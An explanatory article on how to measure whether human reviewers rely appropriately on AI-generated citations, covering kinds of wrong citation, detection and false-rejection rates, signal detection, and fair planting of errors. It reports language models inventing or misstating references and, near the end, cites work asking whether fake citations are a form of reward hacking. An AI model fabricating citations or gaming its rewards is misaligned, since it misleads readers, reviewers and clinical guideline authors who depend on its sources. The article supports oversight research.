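# Measuring whether human reviewers rely appropriately on AI-generated citations: planted errors, review time and reversal rates

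## What does it mean to rely appropriately on an AI-generated citation?

An evidence review sums up the published studies on a question. Systematic reviews in medicine, clinical guidelines and many policy briefs are evidence reviews, and nearly every statement in them carries a citation so that readers can go back to the study behind it. Large language models (the programs that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) now draft parts of these documents and supply the citations, some of which are wrong. The usual safeguard is a person who goes through the draft and accepts or rejects each citation. According to *Citation integrity in the AI era* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), a fabricated or unsupported citation in gut and liver medicine can distort an estimate of risk, the criteria for who gets a treatment, and the recommendation that doctors follow.

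Researchers can test whether human review works as a safeguard by planting citations they know are wrong among sound ones. They record which citations the reviewer accepts, how long each decision takes, and which acceptances are later reversed. To do this, they need to define a wrong citation and a good decision about one.

The unit here is the citation item, which is one claim together with the source cited for it. Suppose a model drafts a review of pain treatment, writes that patients who take opioids for pain rarely become addicted, and cites a short letter from 1980. The letter is real. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes its finding that addiction is rare "in medical patients with no history of addiction". But that finding concerned people in hospital, and much opioid addiction begins at home. By September 2026 the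 letter had more than 1,700 citations on Google Scholar, and when Leung and colleagues examined its citations in 2017, fewer than a fifth acknowledged the hospital setting. People made that mistake without AI, but a model trained on their papers can easily repeat the claim and cite the same letter. The reviewer sees the claim and the reference, and has to accept or reject the item.

### Five kinds of wrong citation

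Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) write in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, that every reference implies that its source exists and supports the claim. A citation can fail on either count or somewhere in between.

| What is wrong | A version of the opioid item | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The work does not exist | The draft cites a follow-up letter that nobody wrote | Search for the title in several bibliographic databases |
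| The work exists, but its details are wrong | The 1980 letter appears under the wrong authors or year | Compare each detail with the publisher's record |
| The work does not support the claim | The draft cites the letter for a statement about dosage | Open the source and look for the passage |
| The work supports only a weaker claim | The draft extends a finding about hospital patients to everyone | Read the passage with its conditions and compare its scope with the claim's |
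| The journal has retracted the work | The draft cites the letter after a (hypothetical) retraction | Look the work up in a database of retractions |

Invented references usually look real because models assemble them from real surnames, real journals and the vocabulary of the field. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a 2025 paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that cited "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", by Alex Brown and James Wilson. They could find no trace of that work. A title search is a quick check, but failing to find a match does not prove that a reference is invented. When Xu and colleagues ran their software over 2.2 million citations from 56,381 conference papers, it flagged 2,530 whose titles matched nothing closely enough. Sixteen assistants then spent about a month looking for them by hand. They located 1,301 of the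 works, classified 490 as websites, code repositories and similar sources, and confirmed only 739 as invalid. A reviewer who had rejected all 2,530 would have been wrong at least half the time. Database queries that fail to go through can also mislead reviewers. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five models in orthodontics, counting citations with failed queries as missing raised the apparent prevalence of hallucinated citations from 74.2% to 89.8%.

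Wrong details are a separate failure, though models commonly produce both. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked models for computer science references from memory and checked each part. Author names were the least accurate part for every model. How much such an error matters depends on the purpose of the review. Sixteen papers in the *GHOSTCITE* collection cite a well-known paper, AugMix, under a garbled title, possibly because the "cite" button on a conference website supplies it, but a reader will still find the paper. Experimenters have to decide in advance whether an error like that makes a citation wrong, because that determines whether a reviewer who accepts it has made a mistake.

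A title search would not catch any of the last three failures in the table. The opioid source exists and its details can all be correct, so a reader can find the problem only by opening the letter, finding the sentence and noticing the hospital setting. Samsonau (2026) separates these checks in *sciwrite-lint*, a program that checks manuscripts. It looks up the work by its identifier, compares the details with the official record, checks the DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers give a paper) against a list of about 60,000 retractions, and then, where it can, fetches the full text to compare the claim with the relevant passages. Passing the earlier checks doesn't show that the source supports the claim. Close reading may not reveal a retraction, because a saved copy may carry no notice and its text still supports the claim as well as it did before. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*,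 Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider real sources cited for claims they don't make both more common than invented sources and harder to detect.

### Four outcomes, two rates

The citation is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or rejects it.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Citation is correct | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| Citation is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

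Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI output that is correct. Accepting the opioid item as the model drafted it is over-reliance. If the draft had said that addiction was rare among hospital patients with no history of it, the item would have been correct, and rejecting it would have been under-reliance. Rejecting a correct item also does harm, because the review loses sound evidence or someone spends an afternoon replacing a good reference.

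These outcomes give two rates over a batch of items. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong items that the reviewer rejects. The false rejection rate, f, is the share of correct items that the reviewer rejects. Both are separate from the error prevalence, q, the share of the batch that is wrong. Suppose 10 items in a batch of 100 are wrong, so q = 0.10. If the reviewer rejects 7 of the 10 wrong items and 9 of the 90 correct ones, then d = 7/10 = 0.70 and f = 9/90 = 0.10. The reviewer has let three errors into the review and excluded nine correct citations.

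Neither the detection rate (d) nor the false rejection rate (f) means much alone. In a side experiment, Xu and colleagues gave each of 13 language models 100 references to judge, half of them valid. Baidu's ERNIE rejected all 50 invalid references (d = 1) but also 44 of the 50 valid ones (f = 0.88), so a user would learn very little from its verdicts. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, found a milder form of this problem in software built to check citations. They used 104 references, 33 of them problematic. RefChecker flagged 32 of the problematic references but also 36 of the 71 sound ones (d = 0.97, f = 0.51). HalluCiteChecker flagged 18 of the problematic references and 20 of the sound ones (d = 0.55, f = 0.28).

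Human reviewers can differ from one another in the same two respects. One is discrimination, the ability to tell wrong items from correct ones. The other is response bias, a tendency to accept or reject regardless of the item. Separating the two takes some arithmetic with d and f.

An override is a reviewer's rejection or change of an AI output at first review. A reversal is the later withdrawal of an acceptance, by the same reviewer or another. For example, the reviewer overrides the opioid item if she strikes it out on Monday. If she accepts it and a co-author removes it from the letter on Thursday, the co-author has reversed her acceptance. Neither term implies that the decision was right, since a reviewer can override a good citation and a co-author can reverse a sound acceptance.

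### Trust, reliance and care

Trust is a reviewer's belief about how dependable the AI's citations are, while reliance is the act of accepting a citation into the review. A questionnaire can measure trust, but measuring reliance requires a record of the reviewer's decisions. Reviewers may rely on citations more or less than they trust them. A reviewer who thinks poorly of the model may still accept forty citations without checking them because the draft is due, and one who thinks well of it may open every source because the protocol requires it.

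Some evidence suggests that trust is a poor proxy for behaviour. Fang and colleagues surveyed 203 researchers with experience of peer review, and those who rated citations in manuscripts as more trustworthy reported checking more of them (the coefficient was 0.36 on the log-odds scale, after adjustment for field, experience and several other factors). Anyone who had assumed that the more trusting reviewers checked fewer citations would have been wrong. However, the survey concerned manuscripts under peer review, the checking was self-reported, and the correlation has many possible explanations. For example, conscientious people may both trust citations more and check more of them.

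A decision can also be correct without being careful. Two reviewers might both correctly accept the repaired opioid item, which mentions hospital patients. One finds the sentence in the letter and compares it with the claim, while the other accepts without looking. The record of decisions would not distinguish them. If the item still had its original wording, the first reviewer would have a good chance of noticing that it omitted the hospital setting, and the second would have none. A careful reviewer can also make a mistake, for example by rejecting a real but obscure report after searching four databases and finding nothing.

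Appropriate reliance describes a pattern of decisions. A reviewer relies appropriately on AI-generated citations to the extent that they accept the correct ones and reject the wrong ones. A single acceptance is almost no evidence of appropriate reliance, even if the citation is sound, and a batch with no wrong citations cannot show it either.

### How many citations are wrong

Two large audits from 2026 counted fabricated references that nobody had caught. In one, Topaz and colleagues examined 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a public archive of journal articles. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure. For each reference with an identifier, the team retrieved the matching record and compared it with the details printed in the paper. Where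 the two disagreed, and after filtering out false alarms, the team searched four databases and counted the reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of them. Of the 97.1 million references verified, 4,046 were fabricated, spread over 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

The system's precision was 91%, so roughly one in eleven of the references it flags may be real. Practical Neurology points out that the team did not estimate how many fabrications the system missed. The team also could not determine what caused the fabrications. Paper mills, which sell manuscripts to order, produce fake references too.

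Zhao and colleagues used a statistical method to estimate how many references are invented. They took 111 million references from PubMed Central and from three servers where researchers post papers before peer review (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN), and counted the titles that matched nothing in the main scholarly databases. Some titles always fail to match, because of parsing errors or obscure sources, so the team used the rate from before the spread of language models as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. Projecting to the end of the year, the team estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025. The method estimates the total but cannot identify which references are invented.

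The two audits report very different rates for PubMed Central, the one archive they both cover. The *Lancet* audit's 4,046 in 97.1 million is about one reference in 24,000, whereas the other audit's 0.27% is about one in 370. Fabrication rose steeply between the periods they cover, but that explains only part of the gap. The *Lancet* audit counted only references with identifiers, which probably explains more of it, since an invented paper will often have none. An excess of unmatched titles can also grow for reasons other than invention. The true figure for PubMed Central may well lie between the two.

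Invented references are rare in finished papers, and 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers in the *Lancet* audit had only one or two. Someone who accepted every reference in PubMed Central without checking would be right that it exists more than 99% of the time, so ordinary work rarely exposes a careless reviewer. Experimenters therefore plant errors, usually at a much higher rate than the natural one, which creates a separate problem. Existing checks stop few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references pass arXiv's moderation. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their journal versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Moderators aren't required to audit reference lists, and nobody recorded whether the journals' reviewers looked at them, so these figures don't show whether reviewers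 missed the invented references or never checked.

Reviewers of AI drafts see the citations before any author has removed the bad ones, and at that stage the rates of invalid citations are much higher. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. The share of invalid references ranged from 14% for DeepSeek's model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan, with GPT-5 at 51%. Switching on web search made no consistent difference, though the setting they used may not have activated the vendors' full search tools. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten systems that search the web and found that 3 to 13% of the links they supplied were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Those pages probably never existed. Even when a link works,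 the page may not support the claim. In a small clinical comparison, *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers could verify all 47 citations from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, but classed 13 of DeepSeek's 39 as fabricated. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Human citations are an imperfect standard for judging AI-generated ones. Mogull pooled 15 studies in 2017 and put the rate of quotation errors, where the source does not support the statement, at 14.5% (95% confidence interval 10.5 to 18.6%). Samsonau, who reports this figure, adds that most of the errors were major, meaning that the source failed to substantiate the assertion, contradicted it or was unrelated to it. The 14.5% rate is about fifty times the share of invented references that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed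 Central. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in date and material, but it suggests that invented references, which a title search guards against, are rarer in published papers than quotation errors.

### What reviewers report checking

Most of the evidence on checking habits comes from reviewers' own reports, and from peer review of manuscripts, which is a different job from checking an AI's citations in an evidence review. In the *GHOSTCITE* survey, only 30 of the 94 respondents answered as reviewers. Seven said they check the reference section carefully, 18 said they skim it and 5 said they do not check it. Two said they frequently click a DOI link to see whether a paper exists, and 24 said they had never suspected a submission of containing a fake reference. The sample is so small that, even if it were random, the true share of careful checkers could be anywhere from about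 12% to 41%.

Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 reviewers before running a larger survey, which fewer than 5% of the people invited answered. The interviewees tended to check the citations that the argument depended on and skip the background. One said that perhaps three to five of a hundred citations in a paper are truly important. In the survey, 88% named lack of time as an obstacle, 63% the difficulty of finding the exact statement in the source, and 40% restricted access to the cited papers. Reviewers would probably miss an error like the opioid letter, because it would often sit in a background paragraph, where they look least, and exposing it requires the slow work of comparing the claim with the source.

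People may check citations less than these reports suggest. Of the 75 AI users in the *GHOSTCITE* survey, 65 said that they verify even a perfect-looking AI reference against an outside source, yet 39 of all 94 respondents admitted that they had pasted in a reference entry from the internet without checking it. The same person could truthfully give both answers, but Xu and colleagues suspect that respondents overstated their diligence.

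## How is appropriate reliance turned into a number?

Suppose a model drafts an evidence review with 200 citations, and an experimenter knows that 20 of them are wrong. Two reviewers check the draft separately. Reviewer A rejects 15 of the wrong citations and 9 of the 180 correct ones. Reviewer B rejects 8 wrong citations and 2 correct ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
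| Rejections of wrong citations, out of 20 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Rejections of correct citations, out of 180 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Right decisions, out of 200 | 186 (93%) | 186 (93%) | 180 (90%) |
| Detection rate, d | 75% | 40% | 0% |
| False rejection rate, f | 5% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Cost, at 10 per missed error and 1 per false rejection | 59 | 122 | 200 |

Accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, is 93% for both reviewers. A catches seven more errors than B but also rejects seven more good citations, so the differences cancel. That score is not much better than the 90% a reviewer would get by accepting the whole draft unread. Only a tenth of the citations are wrong, so a reviewer's handling of them makes up only a tenth of the score.

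The cost row weights mistakes by the harm they do. A missed error may end up in a treatment guideline, while a false rejection may only mean an hour spent looking for another source. Suppose the review team decides that one missed error is as bad as ten false rejections. A's 5 misses then count for 50 and her 9 false rejections for 9, for a total of 59. B's 12 misses and 2 false rejections total 122. The weight of ten is invented, but A has the lower total whenever a miss counts for more than a false rejection.

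An organisation without an answer key may know only how many citations its reviewers reject. That number follows from d, f and the error prevalence q. In a batch of N items, qN are wrong and the reviewer rejects a share d of them. The other (1 − q)N are correct and the reviewer rejects a share f of those. Adding the rejections and dividing by N gives

rejection rate = q·d + (1 − q)·f

The rejection rate is 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12% for A and 5% for B. This rate doesn't determine d and f, because many pairs of values produce the same total. Someone who rejected 24 citations at random would also have a rejection rate of 12%, but would catch two or three of the 20 errors, while A caught 15. The rate also depends on the quality of the draft. With the same d and f, A would reject 40% of a batch if half the citations were wrong, and just under 6% if 1% were wrong.

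### Discrimination and response bias

Reviewer A has a higher detection rate than reviewer B and also a higher false rejection rate. She may be better at recognising wrong citations, or she may be more willing to reject citations in general. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for tasks such as spotting faint blips on radar, is a way to separate these explanations.

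The theory assumes that each item leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Her suspicion of correct items follows a bell curve centred on zero. Her suspicion of wrong items follows a bell curve of the same width, centred d′ ("d-prime") standard deviations higher. She rejects every item that raises her suspicion above some threshold t. The curves lie far apart for a reviewer who reads sources well. A reviewer whose curves overlap a lot can still catch most errors by setting t low, but she will also reject many correct items.

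An experimenter can work out both quantities from d and f. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.75) = 0.67 and z(0.05) = −1.64. The false rejection rate is the share of the correct items' curve above t, which means that t = −z(f). The detection rate is the share of the wrong items' curve above t, which means that t − d′ = −z(d). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the measure of discrimination:

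d′ = z(d) − z(f)

Response bias, written c, is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the threshold, t − d′/2, which works out as

c = −[z(d) + z(f)]/2

A positive c means that the reviewer leans towards accepting, and a negative c that she leans towards rejecting.

For A, d′ = 2.32 and c = 0.49. For B, z(d) = −0.25 and z(f) = −2.29, so d′ = 2.03 and c = 1.27. If B lowered her threshold until she rejected 5% of the correct citations, as A does, the model predicts that she would catch 65% of the wrong ones. So of the 35 points between their detection rates, about 25 come from B's greater reluctance to reject citations (bias) and about 10 from her lower ability to tell wrong citations from correct ones (discrimination).

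The threshold with the lowest expected cost depends on the error prevalence and on the costs of misses and false rejections. In this model, the best c is the natural logarithm of [(1 − q) × cost of a false rejection] / [q × cost of a miss], divided by d′. If one citation in ten is wrong and a miss costs ten times as much as a false rejection, the ratio is 0.9 and the best c is about −0.05, which is close to neutral. Both reviewers therefore accept too readily. If B moved to the best threshold, her expected cost would fall from 122 to about 59, which is A's current cost, even if B got no better at reading sources. A's would fall to about 47. If only one citation in a hundred were wrong, however, the best c for A would be about 0.99, and her current threshold would be too strict.

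These formulas can also be used to compare the two citation checkers that Badalova and Mayr tested. RefChecker separates bad references from good ones far better than HalluCiteChecker (d′ = 1.86, against 0.69). It raised more false alarms because it has a lower threshold for flagging a reference (c = −0.95, against 0.23), so a comparison of false alarms alone would favor HalluCiteChecker.

The model assumes bell curves, which is a rough assumption for invented references, because a title search tends to leave a reviewer either satisfied or very suspicious. Small counts are a bigger problem. If B had wrongly rejected one correct citation instead of two, her d′ would have been 2.29, practically level with A's. If she had rejected no correct citations, it would have been infinite, because z(0) has no finite value. A common fix is to add half an item to each count. With only 20 wrong items, the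 gap in d′ between A and B could easily be due to chance.

The distinction between discrimination and bias still matters when the numbers are too small for d′. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment on advice from a multimodal AI, in which adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The paper warns against reading this gain as an improvement in telling good advice from bad. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the effect of explanations on following the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. If an AI is right more than half the time, anything that makes people accept more of its answers, regardless of whether they are right, will raise an overall score.

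### Judging before and after the AI's answer

Many experiments on reliance use the AI as an adviser. The participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) explain in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that when the final answer matches the AI's, researchers need the first answer to tell whether the participant followed the AI or had agreed with it from the start.

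For a yes-or-no question there are eight combinations of first answer, AI answer and final answer, each either right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the AI agrees with the participant's first answer. If the participant then stays put, nobody can say whose judgement prevailed. If the participant abandons an answer that the AI has just confirmed, it's doubtful whether reliance is the right word for it. The four combinations with disagreement give two rates:

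- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the participant switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the participant was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the participant keeps the first answer, out of those where the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Suppose a tool judges each of 200 citations sound or unsound. Reviewer C judges all 200 herself before she sees the tool's verdicts. She and the tool disagree on 40 citations, and the tool is right on 24 of them. After seeing the verdicts, she switches on 20 of those 24, so her RAIR is 20/24 = 83%. On the 16 where she was right, she keeps her answer 6 times and switches 10 times, so her RSR is 6/16 = 38%. Reviewer D starts with the same 200 answers. He switches on 15 of the 24 (RAIR 63%) and on 5 of the 16 (RSR 69%). Both reviewers end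 up right on 26 of the 40.

RAIR is hard to interpret without RSR, just as d is without f, and the original experiment shows why. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 online participants to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a program that was wrong on half of the 16 reviews each person saw. Without explanations, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%, and they interpreted the high RSR as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But these figures mean that participants switched to the AI's answer 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong, which is almost no discrimination. In the group that saw the influential words highlighted, the switching rates were 38.9% and 30.6%, a useful gap, though the rise in RAIR only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05).

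Later experiments have not settled how explanations affect the two rates. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) used a similar task with 302 participants and found that the same method of highlighting words lowered RAIR. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), RAIR was higher with explanations that included examples than with explanations based on features (by 0.3 to 32.9%, a 99% interval), but RSR was lower with examples than with no explanation (by 1.0 to 24.6%, a 95% interval). Together, these two results look more like a general move towards accepting the AI's answers than the success that reporting RAIR alone would have implied.

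A fall in both rates has a different meaning. When Haduong and Smith gave participants 30 seconds to earn a bonus, RAIR and RSR both dropped in the group whose explanations came from ChatGPT. They put this down to participants rushing and leaning on the AI. Leaning on the AI would explain the lower RSR, but it should have raised RAIR. People who switch less often when the AI is right and more often when it is wrong have become worse at telling the cases apart. (The evidence on RAIR is mixed, since the statistical models that they fitted across conditions found no clear effect of pressure on it.)

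RAIR and RSR suit citation work when the AI gives a verdict on a citation that someone else has chosen. A reviewer can read the opioid letter, decide whether it supports the claim, and only then look at the tool's answer. If the AI supplies the citation in a draft, the reviewer has no opinion about the letter before she sees it there, so there is no first answer to compare with her last. The experimenter could ask her to find her own source for every claim beforehand, but that would measure her skill at searching and remove most of the reason for using the AI.

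*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar objection to before-and-after measures for language models in general. Such measures require cleanly separating the person's contribution from the AI's, which isn't possible when people draft a text with a chatbot over many turns. A reader may also adopt one sentence of an answer and discard the next, so it's often unclear what the unit of reliance should be.

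Citation checking largely avoids the problem with units because the citation item fixes the unit in advance. A reviewer who narrows the opioid claim to hospital patients has neither accepted nor struck out the item, but the experimenter can count the edit as a rejection because the reviewer didn't accept the drafted version. The better measures that Ibrahim and colleagues propose include controlled studies with planted errors, in which researchers compare how often people rely on outputs with how often the outputs are correct.

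### What would a rational reviewer have done?

The experimenter calculates d, f, RAIR and RSR by grading each decision against the answer key. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this standard lacks a statistical foundation and leads to contradictions. In some experiments, a person with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that the person should have followed the AI more. Yet most of the mistakes are wrong AI answers that the person accepted, which the usual definition labels as over-reliance.

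The same thing can happen with citations. In the first batch of 200, suppose a reviewer rejects 2 of the 20 wrong citations and 6 of the 180 correct ones. She has accepted 18 wrong citations and rejected 6 correct ones, so over-reliance looks like her main problem by three to one. But she made 176 right decisions and would have made 180 by accepting everything, which suggests she should have accepted more. If accepting a wrong citation counts ten times as much as rejecting a correct one, her mistakes add up to 186, compared with 200 for accepting everything, so her few rejections were worth making. We can't tell whether she relied on the AI too much or too little without knowing how much each kind of mistake matters.

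Guo and colleagues also object that counting right and wrong decisions gives every mistake the same weight. Following a tool that had a 95% chance of being right is reasonable even when the tool turns out to be wrong, but following it is a bad decision if the reviewer's own judgement was far more dependable. Guo and colleagues would rather compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly.

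They begin with the reliance level, the probability that a person goes with the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. Then they work out four scores:

- The rational baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the person's first answer, whichever is better.
- The rational benchmark is the best expected score from choosing between the two answers case by case, using all the information available. The reliance level of this ideal decision-maker is the appropriate one.
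- The mis-reliant benchmark is the best expected score open to a rational decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- The behavioural score is what the person achieved.

The gap between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two answers, and Guo and colleagues use it to scale two losses. Reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, is the benchmark minus the mis-reliant benchmark, divided by that gap. Discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong occasions, is the mis-reliant benchmark minus the behavioural score, divided by the same gap.

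Suppose that, for reviewers C and D, 20 of their 40 disagreements with the tool are about whether the cited work exists, and the tool is right on 18 of these. The other 20 are about whether the source supports the claim, and the tool is right on only 6. Suppose also that the kind of disagreement is the only clue to whether the tool is right. Each right decision scores one point. The 160 citations on which reviewer and tool agree add the same amount to every score, so we can ignore them.

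A reviewer who always follows the tool scores 24 and one who never follows it scores 16, so the baseline is the higher score, 24. A rational reviewer follows the tool on whether a citation exists and her own reading on whether it supports the claim, and scores 18 + 14 = 32. That is 8 points above the baseline, and the appropriate reliance level is 20 out of 40, or 50%.

C followed the tool 30 times, so her reliance level is 75%. With 30 acceptances, she would have done best to follow the tool on all 20 questions of existence and on 10 of the questions of support, for an expected score of 18 + 3 + 7 = 28. She scored 26. Her reliance loss is (32 − 28)/8 = 0.50 and her discrimination loss is (28 − 26)/8 = 0.25. D followed the tool 20 times, which is the appropriate number, so his reliance loss is zero. He also scored 26, so his discrimination loss is (32 − 26)/8 = 0.75.

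| | Reviewer C | Reviewer D |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 83% | 63% |
| RSR | 38% | 69% |
| Right decisions, out of 40 | 26 | 26 |
| Reliance level (appropriate level 50%) | 75% | 50% |
| Reliance loss | 0.50 | 0 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.25 | 0.75 |

C and D fall short of the benchmark by the same amount, but they need different help. A warning that the tool makes mistakes could help C, but it could harm D, who already follows the tool as often as he should. D needs to learn that the tool is reliable about whether a work exists but not about what the work says.

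When Guo and colleagues applied the framework to published data, they reached a different diagnosis from the original study in one case. In that study, published in 2021, Bansal and colleagues had participants answer questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people do better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than a rational decision-maker would. But this lowered their performance very little, and most of the shortfall was discrimination loss, so telling them to trust the AI less would probably have achieved little.

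The framework can also show when an experiment leaves little room for good judgement to improve the score. In Lai and Tan's 2019 study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that the rational benchmark was barely above the score for always following the AI. The same would happen in a citation trial if the checking tool beat the reviewers on every kind of error.

The two-stage method asks people to answer before they see the AI's answer, which may change how they rely on the AI. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting re-arrest, some participants made a prediction before seeing the AI's, while others saw it immediately. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the results and calculated that the participants who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. RAIR and RSR may therefore not describe reviewers who work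 without giving a first answer.

### What can an experimenter collect?

The framework needs data that citation trials often can't supply. It requires the reviewer's own prior answer, so it has the same difficulty as RAIR and RSR when the AI supplies the citation. It also requires an estimate of how likely the AI and the reviewer each are to be right, given all the available information. The example stipulated those chances for C and D, but real citations are all different texts, and a probability can't be estimated from a single item. Guo and colleagues therefore set upper and lower bounds on the benchmark. The benchmark comes out too high if the sample's frequencies are treated as the true probabilities, because the rational decision-maker then has the benefit of hindsight, and too low if similar cases are grouped, because grouping discards information.

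By comparison, d and f require only an answer key and a record of decisions, and anyone can check a rate such as 15 out of 20 by hand. A reader who disagrees with giving a miss a weight of ten can apply another weight to the same counts. Planting errors also partly answers the complaint about hindsight, because an experimenter can choose wrong items whose faults a reviewer could have found with the sources at hand, and clean items that hold up under the same check. A wrong decision then usually means that the reviewer checked badly or not at all. And d′ and c roughly separate discrimination from reliance without requiring a prior answer. For a draft with citations supplied by the AI, d and f are probably the better choice, together with the error prevalence and a stated weight for misses.

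They can still hide D's kind of problem. Suppose that 12 of the 20 wrong citations in the first batch were invented works and 8 were overstated findings. A's detection rate of 75% could mean that she caught all 12 invented works but only 3 of the 8 overstated findings. Only a separate detection rate for each kind of error would show this.

Researchers have not agreed on which of these measures to use. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched two databases for experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and 22 studies met their criteria. Ten used what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which compares the final decision with the AI's answer. Ten used RAIR and RSR or something close to them. Two used a scheme that names all eight combinations according to whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. Suppose a reviewer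 believes that an invented reference is real, the tool agrees, and she accepts it. That is over-reliance in the traditional view and "detrimental reliance" in the eight-name scheme, but it doesn't count towards RAIR or RSR.

Sixteen of the 22 studies reported accuracy, which does not separate A from B. Thirteen reported over-reliance but only eight reported under-reliance, and the review lists five that reported over-reliance alone. The figures from those five studies cannot show whether an intervention improved people's judgement or just made them reject more. The review's tables of measures do not include d′ and c or the losses of Guo and colleagues. Twenty of the studies used a two-stage design, which is not possible when an AI supplies the citations, and none of the listed tasks was checking citations.

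The term "over-reliance" can refer to different rates. Raees and Papangelis define it in their appendix as the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, divided by all cases of initial disagreement. For reviewer C, that is 10 out of 40, or 25%. Dividing instead by the 16 disagreements in which the tool was wrong gives 63%. Readers can calculate both rates if a study reports its counts.

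## How are citation errors planted so that the test is fair?

The detection rate d and the false rejection rate f are reliable only if the answer key is correct and the planted errors look like the sound items. Most of the work in building a fair test goes into meeting these two conditions. If the key lists a wrong citation as correct, the test counts a reviewer who spots the fault as under-reliant. If the planted errors are longer or vaguer than the sound items, a reviewer can score well without opening a single source.

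Much of the published experience with planting errors comes from tests of AI reviewers, programs that read a paper and write a referee's report on it. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues put 357 errors into 30 recent preprints in astrophysics and machine learning (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026). Litvak put 100 errors into ten psychology papers (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026). Dycke and Gurevych damaged the reasoning of 133 papers on AI and language processing (*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, 2025). An experimenter can learn from these tests how to build items, but not how often human reviewers catch errors.

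### Choosing claims and verifying the clean items

The experimenter starts with claims from a real draft, each with a source that participants can open in full. Well-known claims are a poor choice because they may test participants' memory more than their checking. Zubeldia and colleagues judged that general knowledge of the field was enough to catch 14 of their 45 citation errors in machine learning, but only 4 of 45 in astrophysics. GPT-5.5, working from detailed instructions and unable to fetch the cited papers, caught 58% of the citation errors in machine learning and 18% in astrophysics. The team's own system, Skepthical, downloads and reads the cited papers, and its rates were much closer together (53% and 47%). The 1980 opioid letter would be a bad item for pain specialists because many of them know its history.

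The experimenter needs clean items to measure f. Litvak had no clean papers and did not measure false alarms. In one setting GPT-5.5 caught 66 of the 100 errors, but it made 704 comments on the ten papers, and nobody knows how many of the other comments were justified.

Zubeldia and colleagues gave each AI reviewer an unaltered copy of every paper alongside three altered ones. An unaltered paper can still contain errors, however. On the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, Skepthical raised 106 issues, of which the automated adjudication classed only about three as clearly false and the rest as genuine faults or open to argument. A citation item therefore counts as clean only after someone has opened the source, found the passage that supports the claim and noted where it is.

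Software is a risky substitute for that step. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, collected citations from twelve openly available language models and looked them up in five databases. On a sample of 50, this automated verification agreed with blind human labels only 46% of the time (95% interval 33 to 60%). Adding a language model that could search the web raised agreement to 96%. However, 88% of the sample was real, so a program that called every citation real would have scored 88%, and the difference between the two scores could be chance. On a second sample, with more fabrications, the combined system scored 72%, compared with 55% for calling every citation real.

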